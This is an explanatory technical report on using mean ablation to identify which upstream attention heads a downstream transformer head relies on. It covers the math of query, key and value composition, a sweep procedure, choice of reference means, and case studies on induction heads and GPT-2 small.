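# Using Mean Ablation to Find Which Earlier Attention Heads a Later Head Relies On

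## How an attention head can depend on an earlier one

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. A head's attention pattern is a table of weights that shows how each position divides its attention between itself and each earlier position. The pattern changes with the text, and beyond the first layer it can also depend on what earlier heads have computed. Mean ablation is one way to find which earlier heads a later head relies on. A researcher replaces one earlier head's output with its average over a dataset, runs the model again and measures how much the later head's pattern has changed.

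People usually say that attention heads "look", "read" and "write". These words are shorthand for arithmetic on vectors.

### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which researchers have used for many of these experiments, has 768 numbers in each vector and 12 layers of 12 heads each. Every layer also has an MLP (or feed-forward block), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP computes its output from the current vectors and adds it to the vector at each position, without overwriting what was there.

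The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. At position $i$, a head in layer $\ell$ receives a vector that Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as an exact sum:

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

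The embedding terms stand for the token and its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$, a head or an MLP in an earlier layer, has added at position $i$. (Some models drop the position term and bring position in only when a head compares two tokens.)

Because the total is a sum, an experimenter can replace one head's term with another vector without changing the other terms already in it. All later computations then use the altered sum.

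An attention head can depend only on heads in earlier layers. The heads in one layer all read the same $x_i$ and run in parallel, and their outputs enter the stream only after they have finished, so they cannot affect each other. The later head whose attention pattern is to be explained is called the downstream head, and the heads in earlier layers are its upstream heads. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 108 upstream heads, while a head in the first layer has none. Heads in a GPT-style model also cannot attend to later tokens, so what an upstream head writes at position 20 cannot change where a downstream head attends from position 15.

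### Where a head looks and what it writes

A head has two halves. One decides where it looks. From the position that does the looking, the head computes a query, $W_Q^\top x_i$, and from each position it might look at, a key, $W_K^\top x_j$. Both are short vectors, of 64 entries in GPT-2 small. Their dot product is the attention score. If one multiplies the two weight matrices together beforehand, $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$, the score is

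$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j$$

The softmax then turns the scores for one query position into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik}/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query, and the weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern.

The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores at every position. Suppose a query position can attend to three keys, with scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0. The key that scores 2 gets a weight of 0.79. If one of the zeros rises to 2, that weight falls to 0.47, even though the key's own score hasn't changed. Adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. So an upstream head can change a score without changing any attention weight, and it can reduce the attention to a token without changing that token's score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language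 Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) bases its tracing method on this point. It judges an upstream contribution by its effect on the final weight, whereas an earlier version of the method used only the scores, and the circuits it recovers are 2 to 10 times smaller.

The other half of the head decides what it writes. It computes a value, $W_V^\top x_j$, at each position, averages the values using the attention pattern as weights, and sends the result through an output matrix $W_O$ back into the stream:

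$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_V W_O)^\top x_j$$

The two halves use separate weights, and one can study either while holding the other fixed.

These formulas omit bias terms and LayerNorm. Many models add constant bias terms to the queries and keys. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) absorbs them by appending a 1 to each $x_i$ and enlarging $\Omega$ to match. Omitting LayerNorm, which rescales the stream vector before a head reads it, causes more trouble. Removing one component's output changes the scale of all the others, so the sums below hold only approximately. An ablation runs the real model, including LayerNorm, so this simplification doesn't affect its results.

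### Entering by the query, the key or the value

Now single out one upstream head. Call its output at position $i$ $u_i$, and call the rest of the stream $z_i$, so that $x_i = z_i + u_i$. The downstream head's score becomes

$$s_{ij} = z_i^\top \Omega z_j + \underbrace{u_i^\top \Omega z_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{z_i^\top \Omega u_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{u_i^\top \Omega u_j}_{\text{both}}$$

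The upstream head can affect the downstream head's query, by writing at the position the downstream head attends from, or its key, by writing at a position it might attend to. Wang proves that the term with the upstream head in both the query and the key adds no independent channel. The upstream head can also affect the downstream head's values. If $u_j$ enters the values, it changes what the downstream head carries away from position $j$, but it doesn't change the attention pattern, because $A_{ij}$ does not contain the values. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes Q-, K- and V-composition. A test that measures the downstream head's attention pattern can detect the query and key routes but not the value route.

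A well-documented case of the query route comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and a few late heads, called Name Mover Heads, supply it by attending to her name and copying it. Heads in earlier layers attend from the last token to the second "John" and write into the Name Movers' queries, which reduces the Name Movers' attention to John. These earlier heads are therefore called S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject). The researchers found them by changing what reached the Name Movers' queries and measuring the effect on the difference between the model's logits for "Mary" and "John". They then compared the Name Movers' attention before and after the same change.

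An attention score depends only on the two positions being compared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that a head therefore cannot, by itself, choose a token based on the token before it. An earlier head can make this possible through the key route, by copying each token's identity into the next position, where the later head computes its keys. Induction heads use this to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

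*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how a model assembles a word split into several tokens, gives an example of the value route. Replacing activations in a few layer 1 heads accounted for much of the effect, and nearly all of that came through the value vectors at the word's first token. Replacing queries, keys or whole attention patterns changed almost nothing. The study measured how the model handled the word, not a later head's attention, and a sweep over attention patterns would have missed the link.

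Since the attention score is a product of a query and a key, a strong signal in one has no effect without a matching signal in the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes one part of a layer-1 query matrix that responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be" but has no causal importance on many of them, because no earlier token has a matching key. Whether an upstream head matters can therefore vary from sentence to sentence.

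### What counts as a collaborator

In this report, a collaborator is an earlier head whose input-dependent output changes where the later head attends. A head that adds the same vector for every text doesn't count. That vector may well change the later head's attention, but it carries no information about the particular text.

The definition includes indirect dependence, where an upstream head may alter what an intermediate head or MLP computes, and that component may alter the later head's query or key. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a dependence of this kind, though the upstream component was an MLP. Replacing the first MLP's output lowered a later head's attention to a repeated mention at all three model sizes. When the experimenters let the change reach the later head only by the direct route, that attention did not fall.

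Calling an earlier head a collaborator means only that the later head depends on it. The two heads need not push the model toward the same answer. The S-Inhibition Heads are collaborators of the Name Movers because they stop the Name Movers from attending to John. Wang and colleagues also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names much as the Name Movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to, making the correct answer less likely. An earlier head that directs one of these heads to Mary is still its collaborator, even though the model would do better on the task without that effect.

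### Why attention maps do not settle dependence

An earlier head's attention pattern shows where the head reads, but not what it writes or whether any later head uses that output. Plotting every head's pattern and looking for ones that seem to fit together is the easiest way to search for heads that work together, but it is therefore not enough to identify them. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that anyone who overlooks how a previous-token head contributes to later heads' keys will misjudge what it is for.

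The broader case against treating attention as an explanation is older and mostly concerns the model's output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace it to 2019 work in which Jain and Wallace obtained identical predictions from very different attention patterns. More recently, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examined heads that read a persuasive passage and whose outputs affected the model's answer. From the text of the target answer, these heads sent only 39.7% of their attention to the passage. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked 324 heads in a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Flattening the attention of the top five or ten left the model's predictions intact, whereas removing 20 heads at random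 made them slightly but measurably worse.

Inspecting the vectors that heads write is of limited help in finding which earlier heads a later one relies on. Franco and Crovella note that most upstream heads write at least something into the query or key space of every later head, so almost all of them look like candidates. The weights are similarly limited, because they show which channels a model could use but not which ones it uses on a given text. Wang computed how well each head's output directions line up with each later head's input directions and found 70–89% of head pairs far from chance, some aligned much more than chance would predict and others much less.

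In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella ask a counterfactual question: which components' outputs, if absent, would have stopped the head from attending where it did? They answer it by subtracting contributions from the downstream head's input in a single run. This is quick, but it treats everything between the two heads as fixed. Intervening on the upstream head and letting the rest of the model recompute also captures indirect effects.

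Ablation is the simplest such intervention. It replaces a component's output during a run with zeros, an average or something else, so that the output no longer carries information about the current input. Ablating attention heads grew out of pruning, the attempt to make models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off a translation model's heads one at a time. Removing only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a significant difference to translation quality, and removing four of those improved it. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained a gate on each head and could close 38 of the 48 gates while losing 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard translation score. Researchers later turned from saving computation to understanding the model. Olsson and colleagues liken removing a head to a genetic knockout,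 in which researchers disable a gene to learn what it does, and "knockout" has become another name for ablation.

All of these studies scored the model's output. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) scored a later head's attention instead. The study gave Qwen2.5-1.5B sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts. After head 13-4 was ablated, the induction head in the next layer, 14-3, still attended mostly to successors, but it almost entirely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. Head 14-3 therefore relies on head 13-4, but for a different reason than 13-4's attention map suggests. Head 13-4 always attends to the token just before, so one would guess from the map that it passes on that token's identity and that 14-3 could not find successors at all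 without it.

Pattern-preserving ablation, a common variant, is useless for this purpose. The researcher first runs the intact model and records every attention pattern, then removes the head and forces the later heads to reuse the recorded patterns. Olsson and colleagues used this method, as did *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), where preserving the patterns made little difference to results about the model's output. With the patterns frozen, the removed head can affect later heads only through their values, so the downstream head's attention cannot change. A search for the earlier heads it relies on has to let every later layer recompute its attention.

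## Running the test, one earlier head at a time

A sweep ablates one upstream head per run and records the downstream head's attention pattern. The heads whose ablation changes the pattern most are the candidate collaborators. The loop takes only a few lines of code, and most of the decisions that require judgement are made before running it.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses the downstream head and the specific attention to explain, such as the weight the last token gives to a certain name. The attention must be specified because one head can do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from one newline to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split the year 1776 in two. When attending between newlines, the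 head relies on character-counting heads in the layer before. It would probably need them little for split years, so a sweep that averaged over all three kinds of attention would dilute their measured effect.

The researcher next chooses prompts on which the downstream head clearly shows the attention being studied. If the head gives the name a weight of only 0.05 before ablation, no ablation can lower it by much. For heads that continue repeated text, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses 25 random tokens repeated four times, with a start-of-sequence token in front. Without that first token, some heads that matched repetitions in real text scored oddly low on the test sequences. The researcher also sets some prompts aside for a final check.

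The rest is mechanical:

```
target  = the downstream head, in layer L
prompts = texts on which target shows the attention in question
fresh   = more such texts, set aside

run the intact model on prompts
clean = target's attention pattern

run the intact model on the reference dataset
for each head u in layers 0 to L-1:
    mean[u] = average output of u

for each head u in layers 0 to L-1:
    run the model on prompts, putting mean[u] in place of u's output
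        (recompute everything after u; stop at target's pattern)
    new[u]    = target's attention pattern
    effect[u] = size of the change from clean to new[u]

rank the heads by effect
repeat the last loop on fresh, for the top few heads only
```

One pass over the reference dataset gives the means for all the upstream heads. The choice of texts affects the result, as the next section explains. Code often makes the replacement slightly earlier than in the formulas. Wang, for instance, freezes a head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors at its mean over a corpus, before the output matrix $W_O$ is applied. Since $W_O$ is the same for every text, this is equivalent to freezing the head's output at its mean.

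The downstream head's whole attention pattern is worth storing, not only the chosen weight, because it shows where attention went when that weight drops. The simplest measure of effect is the average drop in the chosen weight, though other measures have advantages, which a later section compares.

Each head's effect is estimated from a limited number of texts, so the largest of 60 estimates is likely to be too large. Retesting the top heads on prompts that weren't used to choose them removes this bias. A head that ranks first on one set of prompts and twentieth on another probably isn't a collaborator on this kind of text, or is one only for some of the prompts.

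Two quick checks catch most programming errors. Replacing a head's output with its own output on the same prompt should reproduce the clean pattern, apart from rounding. Ablating a head in the downstream head's own layer, or in a later one, must leave the pattern exactly the same. If every upstream head also has an effect of exactly zero, the code is probably reusing stored patterns.

### What a sweep costs

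A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0, has 60 upstream heads. Testing them all therefore takes 60 partial runs for each batch of prompts, plus the clean run and the pass that computes the means.

Each run can start at the ablated layer, from a saved copy of the residual stream, because nothing earlier has changed. It can stop at the downstream head's queries and keys, because nothing later affects that head's attention pattern. A run that ablates a head in layer 4 recomputes little more than that layer's MLP, while a run for layer 0 recomputes an MLP and four whole layers. Together, the 60 runs take about as much computation as 13 passes through all twelve layers.

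Someone who wants to explain every head in the model needs only one sweep. They ablate each head in layers 0 to 10 once, let each run continue to the last layer and store the attention patterns of all the later heads. In GPT-2 small, this takes 132 runs and covers all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head.

Larger models have more heads to ablate, and each run takes more compute. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head once grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, because the number of heads grows roughly as $N^{0.33}$ and the compute per run as $N$. By that estimate, ablating every head in a model with 1,000 times the parameters takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Olsson and colleagues made more than 50,000 head ablations, each on 10,000 examples, but only on their small models. They were following every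 head through training, which takes far more compute than testing which earlier heads a single head relies on in one trained model.

### Why the model must recompute its patterns

A sweep uses what Olsson and colleagues call a full ablation, except that it replaces the earlier head's output with a mean instead of zeros. The model runs once with this replacement and recomputes every later query, key, value and attention pattern. Their pattern-preserving ablation would not work here because it reuses the intact model's attention patterns, and a sweep measures how those patterns change. Every earlier head would have a measured effect of zero, even if removing it would make the later head attend somewhere else entirely.

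Olsson and colleagues had a good reason to freeze the attention patterns in their main results. With fixed patterns, each head is a linear function of its input. In a model without MLPs, removing a head then subtracts every term containing that head from the output (apart from a rescaling by LayerNorm), so the head's contribution to the model's predictions is well defined.

Freezing the attention patterns can greatly understate the importance of some heads, though. If a head only controls where later heads attend, its contribution stays in the frozen patterns after the head is ablated. With patterns frozen, Olsson and colleagues found that nearly all the in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer) in small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. This doesn't mean that induction heads work alone, because the experiment preserved whatever earlier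 heads did to direct their attention.

### A toy case

Suppose the downstream head can attend to three tokens, with scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^0} = 0.936$$

Three earlier heads contributed to these scores. Head A added 3 to the first token's score, head B added 1 to each of the three scores, and head C subtracted 1 from the third. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each head's average output adds nothing to the scores, so mean-ablating a head just removes its contribution.

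| Ablated head | Scores | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 |
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422 |
| B | 3, 0, −1 | 0.936 |
| C | 4, 1, 1 | 0.909 |

Ablating head A has by far the largest effect. It makes the scores of the first two tokens equal and reduces the later head's attention to the first token by more than half. Ablating head B has no effect, even though B contributed to every score, because changing all the scores by the same amount leaves the softmax output unchanged. Ablating head C slightly changes the attention to a token whose score C didn't contribute to.

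The assumption about averages matters for head A. If A added the same 3 to the first token's score on every text, its average output would also add 3. Mean ablation would then leave the attention pattern unchanged, and A would rightly not count as a collaborator.

In a real model the effects aren't this tidy, because LayerNorm and the heads and MLPs in between also respond to the missing output.

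### Induction heads as a real case

Induction heads are a natural place to try a sweep because researchers already know a good deal about what they depend on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines them by two behaviors on repeated random tokens: they attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and they raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. For example, if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and makes the model more likely to predict B. A sweep concerns only where the head attends.

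The head can find B only because a previous-token head (one that attends from each token to the one before) has already copied A's identity into B's position. This is why induction heads do not form in single-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model the missing information for free. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

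$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change showed the sharp gain in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never show. The experiment measured prediction loss, not attention, but it fits the idea that the earlier head contributes by shifting key information by one position.

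So when the sweep's target is an induction head, ablating the previous-token head should remove much of the target's attention to B, because B's key no longer carries A's identity. The lost attention may well go to the first token of the text, where induction heads in one small model often attend when the current token hasn't occurred before. Ablating most other heads should have little effect.

In GPT-2, a sweep could also find a different type of earlier head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to perform induction, which uses the query. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position forward. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, B. This earlier head writes at the position the induction head attends from, whereas the previous-token head writes at the position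 the induction head attends to. Ablating either earlier head at all positions would change the same attention weight, so you couldn't tell from the size of the change alone which route the induction head used.

### How far the simple account goes

In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that he and his colleagues had replaced attention scores in two-layer attention-only models with simple rules. For a previous-token head, they used an idealised version that always attends to the previous token. This reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches of a single token reversed about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

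A stricter test, on a similar model with eight heads in each of its two layers, gave less support to the simple account. Researchers used causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation through resample ablation. They listed every path through the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant, fed those paths activations from another, randomly chosen text, and checked how much of the model's performance remained. They measured the loss on tokens where repetition tends to help, which was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on the wrong text. An explanation scores 100% if it closes this whole gap, meaning that the loss stays at 0.160 after scrubbing.

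In the simple account, the previous-token head alone supplies the keys, while the token embeddings supply the queries and values. The researchers then broadened this account step by step. The table shows the share of the gap that each account recovered.

| Input to the induction heads | Simple account | Broader account |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 90% | 97% |
| Keys | 79% | 94% |
| Queries | 51% | 97% |
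| All three together | 35% | 89% |

The queries account for the largest shortfall. Much of the improvement came from including three more first-layer heads, which mostly attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. What these heads write depends on the token, and the induction heads' queries use it, even though on an attention map the first-layer heads seem to fetch only information that is already there. The broader account also lets queries and keys draw on the last three tokens instead of one, and it allows for places where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, that head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

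These figures measure loss, but the rows for keys and queries also give evidence about attention, because changing a head's queries or keys can affect its output only by changing where it attends. A sweep of this model, in which each induction head has just eight upstream heads, should therefore rank the previous-token head near the top and find real effects for several others. Someone who knew only the textbook description might mistake those other effects for noise.

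### Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small

In a larger model, several heads may share the previous-token role. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more attention on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance. Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) has by far the strongest preference, giving the previous token about 100 times as much attention on average as the distance with the next most attention. The ratio is about three for L2H2 and L3H3, the next best-known examples.

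These earlier heads find the previous token indirectly. Their attention scores rise with a token's position in the text. The model blocks attention to future tokens, so the current token is the latest one available. But the heads also give low scores to tokens that resemble the current one, and the current token resembles itself most. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. The method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because both copies get low scores.

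L4H11's scores, by contrast, have a distinct peak at the previous token, as if the head had direct information about which token that is. One account therefore describes it as an aggregator that combines rough signals from six earlier heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six show the low score at the current token.

Three interventions support this account, each judged by its effect on L4H11's own attention. Giving each block of ten neighbouring positions the same positional embedding left L4H11's pattern nearly unchanged, so the head doesn't get precise positions from those embeddings. Blurring the position information in the residual stream just before layer 4 also had little effect, though doing the same just before layer 2 badly damaged L2H2. Stopping every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted L4H11's pattern.

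None of these experiments ablated the six heads one at a time. The third comes closest, but it restricted all 48 heads in the first four layers at once. It shows that L4H11 depends on something those layers compute by attending to the previous token, but not which heads compute it. The six heads were chosen by how their attention scores looked, and the list isn't presented as complete.

A sweep with L4H11 as the downstream head would need 48 runs and would test the account directly. But small effects for all six heads wouldn't refute it, because if L4H11 does combine several versions of the same signal, it may still work well enough with one of them missing.

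The same difficulty arises one step later, where L4H11 is itself the upstream head. The model depends on L4H11 less heavily than the head's weights suggest. Comparing weights alone, Wang finds that it ranks first among all the heads that could write into the keys of each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads. But in an experiment where GPT-2 had to repeat a short list of words, altering the attention pattern so that L4H11 passed on the wrong word as the previous one hardly changed the model's prediction. The model switched to the wrong continuation, with a probability of 65%, only when the head's output was also doubled.

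This is likely because later heads also read the rougher previous-token heads directly. If so, a sweep for one of the induction heads should rank L4H11 high, with the rest of the effect spread over several other heads. Ablating such heads as a group has a larger effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens to zero in two larger models, from baselines of only 4.05% and 1.00%.

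### What published sweeps have measured

Most head-by-head ablations measure the effect on the model's output. The closest recent example to the procedure above is *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026), which studies small diffusion language models. These models fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right, and their heads can attend in both directions. To complete a repeated passage, the model can use the token before the gap, the token after it, or both.

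Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of each first-layer head in turn with its mean, computed separately for each position over prompts without repetition. Two heads stood out in every model, one attending to the previous token and one to the next. In the two-layer models, repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) when the model copied from earlier in the text. Ablating the previous-token head removed 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and ablating the next-token head removed 1.6 to 2.1. Ablating heads that attend two positions away removed only 0.4 to 0.7.

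In one model, the two main losses add up to 4.2 nats, even though only 3.6 nats could be lost. Both ablations disrupt the same later step, so their effects overlap. Dividing each effect in a sweep by the total would therefore give meaningless percentages.

These losses concern the output, so they don't establish that the two heads affect where later heads attend. Catruna and Radoi established this by splitting the induction heads' attention scores into contributions from earlier components. They used versions of the models without LayerNorm so that the contributions would add up. The largest term, 2.7 to 8.3, came from the same first-layer head acting on both the query and the key. Every other term was below 2.4. An ordinary induction head can build its query from the current token, but here the current token is the same mask everywhere, so an earlier head has to supply the query too.

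The model computed the second layer's attention patterns in each of those ablation runs. Storing them would have made the experiment a sweep of the kind this report describes, with almost no extra work.

Franco and Crovella combine the two measures differently. They choose links by how much an upstream head contributes to a downstream head's attention score, then test the links by removing the relevant part of the upstream head's output and checking how well GPT-2 small still performs the task. Almost all the links they tested mattered for performance, but a drop in performance doesn't show how far the downstream head's attention moved. Saanum and colleagues did measure a later head's attention after an ablation, in their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

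Researchers sometimes don't need ablation to find an earlier head that a later head relies on. Luger and colleagues investigated why, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and for the other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. The head seemed to attend from a country to things associated with a different country, but "a" isn't associated with any country.

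They looked for and found an earlier head that attended from "a" to the only Zambian word before it, the name of a charity. This earlier head wrote information about Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head read through its key. The search relied on one pair of tokens and a good guess about what to look for. They changed the prompt but did not ablate the earlier head, so the last step remained untested. A single mean ablation of that head, measuring the attention weight from "Ivory" to "a", would show how much of the 0.87 depends on it.

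## Choosing the data and positions for the mean

A sweep replaces each upstream head's output with its average over a reference dataset. This removes what varies across the dataset but keeps what is constant, so the choice of dataset can change which heads rank highest.

To see why, split the head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$u(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over the reference dataset, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between its output on prompt $x$ and that average. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, so it removes only $\delta(x)$. If a fact holds for every reference prompt, anything the head writes to represent it is part of $\mu$, and ablation doesn't remove it.

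Suppose an upstream head writes 1 along some direction of the residual stream when a name has already occurred in the sentence, and 0 otherwise. The downstream head's attention pattern depends on this value. On a test prompt with a repeated name, the upstream head writes 1. If every reference prompt also repeats a name, the mean is 1 and ablation changes nothing. If no reference prompt does, the mean is 0 and ablation removes the whole signal. If half of them do, the mean is 0.5 and ablation removes half the signal. The sweep therefore produces three different results, even though the downstream head relies on the upstream head to the same degree in all three cases.

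### Three unrelated names

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with their sentences about Mary and John. Every prompt in the task names two people and then repeats one of the names, in this case John. The model has to detect the repetition to find the right answer, and an average over these prompts would preserve the information that a name occurs twice.

They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the mean contains no information about a repeated name. It still contains information that both kinds of sentence share, such as the fact that a head is writing a name and not some other word.

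The task has 15 sentence templates, and a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. Averaging across templates would mix these roles, so the ablation would remove grammatical information as well as information about names. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate mean for each template, within which the grammar is constant.

Using the three-name mean limits which earlier heads a sweep can find. If the downstream head attends to Mary, the sweep can find the earlier heads that supply information about which names occur and which one recurs. It would show no effect for an earlier head that only marks the last token as a place where a name should come next, even if the downstream head needs that mark. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make the general point that the choice of ablation partly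 determines the task being studied.

It is less clear how often the choice matters in practice. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on this task and measured the change in the output by KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The average was 0.0405 with means from the original prompts and 0.0412 with means from three-name prompts. One likely reason for the similarity is that the repeated name varies even among the original prompts, so both means remove information about which name is repeated. But an average over 156 components could easily hide a few heads for which the choice matters a lot, and these figures measure changes in the output, not in a later head's attention.

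### One mean per position, or one for all

The simplest mean is a single vector per head, averaged over every token position in the dataset. The alternative is a separate mean for each position, which keeps whatever the head writes at that position on every text, including any information about the position itself that the single mean would remove.

The choice between a per-position mean and a pooled mean would matter in a tiny transformer studied by Miller and colleagues, which was compiled from a program instead of trained. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. From one connection into its attention head, the head uses only each token's position. Replacing that connection's values with those from another text does no harm, because the positions are the same in every text. A per-position mean would also preserve the position information, but a mean pooled across positions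 would destroy it.

Per-position means are a better fit than means pooled across positions. If an earlier head writes the same output at position 12 whatever the text, that output doesn't depend on the input, so the head shouldn't count as one the later head relies on. Replacing the output with its per-position mean leaves it unchanged, but replacing it with a pooled mean can change it enough for the head to rank high in a sweep.

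Many models begin every prompt with the same special token. Heads in a GPT-style model cannot look ahead, so their output at that token is identical for every prompt. Li and Janson leave this position unablated because it cannot distinguish one prompt from another and because heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal. Per-position means leave it unchanged automatically, since the average of identical vectors is the same vector. With a pooled mean, the code has to skip the position, because the replacement may otherwise change the first token's key in the downstream head and, with it, the whole attention pattern.

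For experiments that used one constant vector at all positions, Li and Janson started from the mean over positions after 9 because early positional embeddings may have peculiar effects.

Per-position means are unreliable when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches position 24, the mean there is the head's output on that prompt. Ablating the head at that position changes nothing on that prompt, and on any other prompt of the same length it inserts information about the wrong text. Li and Janson use a separate mean for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and a single pooled mean for all later positions.

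That solution is awkward for many sweeps, because the attention of interest often starts from the last token, where the pooling happens. One can also count positions from the end of the prompt. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this when it tests how well models answer from ten worked examples. It averages each head's output at the last prompt token, then substitutes that average there and at each token the model generates. Where all the prompts follow a template, as in the indirect-object task, one can align positions by role, such as the first name, the repeated name and the final "to".

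### How many prompts

An average over too few prompts still contains traces of those particular prompts. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean of $n$ independently drawn prompts and $\mu$ is the true average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{n}$$

The typical error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the typical size of $\delta$, the part that ablation is supposed to remove. With 7 prompts in the mean, the error is about 38% of that size, with 100 it is 10%, and with 20,000 it is 0.7%. Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce this error, because every run in the sweep inserts the same slightly wrong vector.

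Published sample sizes span nearly this whole range. Wang and colleagues used about seven examples per template, according to Miller and colleagues, while Li and Janson average over 20,000 samples. Miller and colleagues also varied the number of three-name prompts in the mean and re-ran a test from the original work, which ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the preference for the right name remains. The circuit appeared to perform better as more prompts went into the mean.

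That test scores the output and replaces most of the model's heads at once, so the errors in many means can add up. A sweep replaces one head per run, so it is probably less sensitive to these errors. Still, a single pass over the reference dataset gives all the means, so there is little reason to stop at seven.

### Task prompts or general text

Averaging over prompts from the task itself is convenient, but the resulting mean can carry information about the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses this to find heads that convey the task shown by a set of examples. For each of 29 tasks, the researchers averaged a head's last-token output over 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the labels in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task properly, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head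 scores high if this makes the correct answer more likely, which means that its mean alone carries some information about the task.

Ablating the head with that same mean would leave this information in place, so the head would look less important than it is. For ablation, the study averages over all 29 tasks together and tests on 19 others. For a different experiment, on prediction loss in ordinary documents, it uses means from natural text.

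Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, computed the means from general text even for artificial tasks. In one of these tasks, the model saw labelled strings of letters and had to tell repeating patterns such as "X H X H" from random ones. To compute the means, they joined sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English into 500 samples of 3,000 tokens and averaged each head's activations over the samples. They then cut the result to the length of the test prompt, which implies a separate mean for each position.

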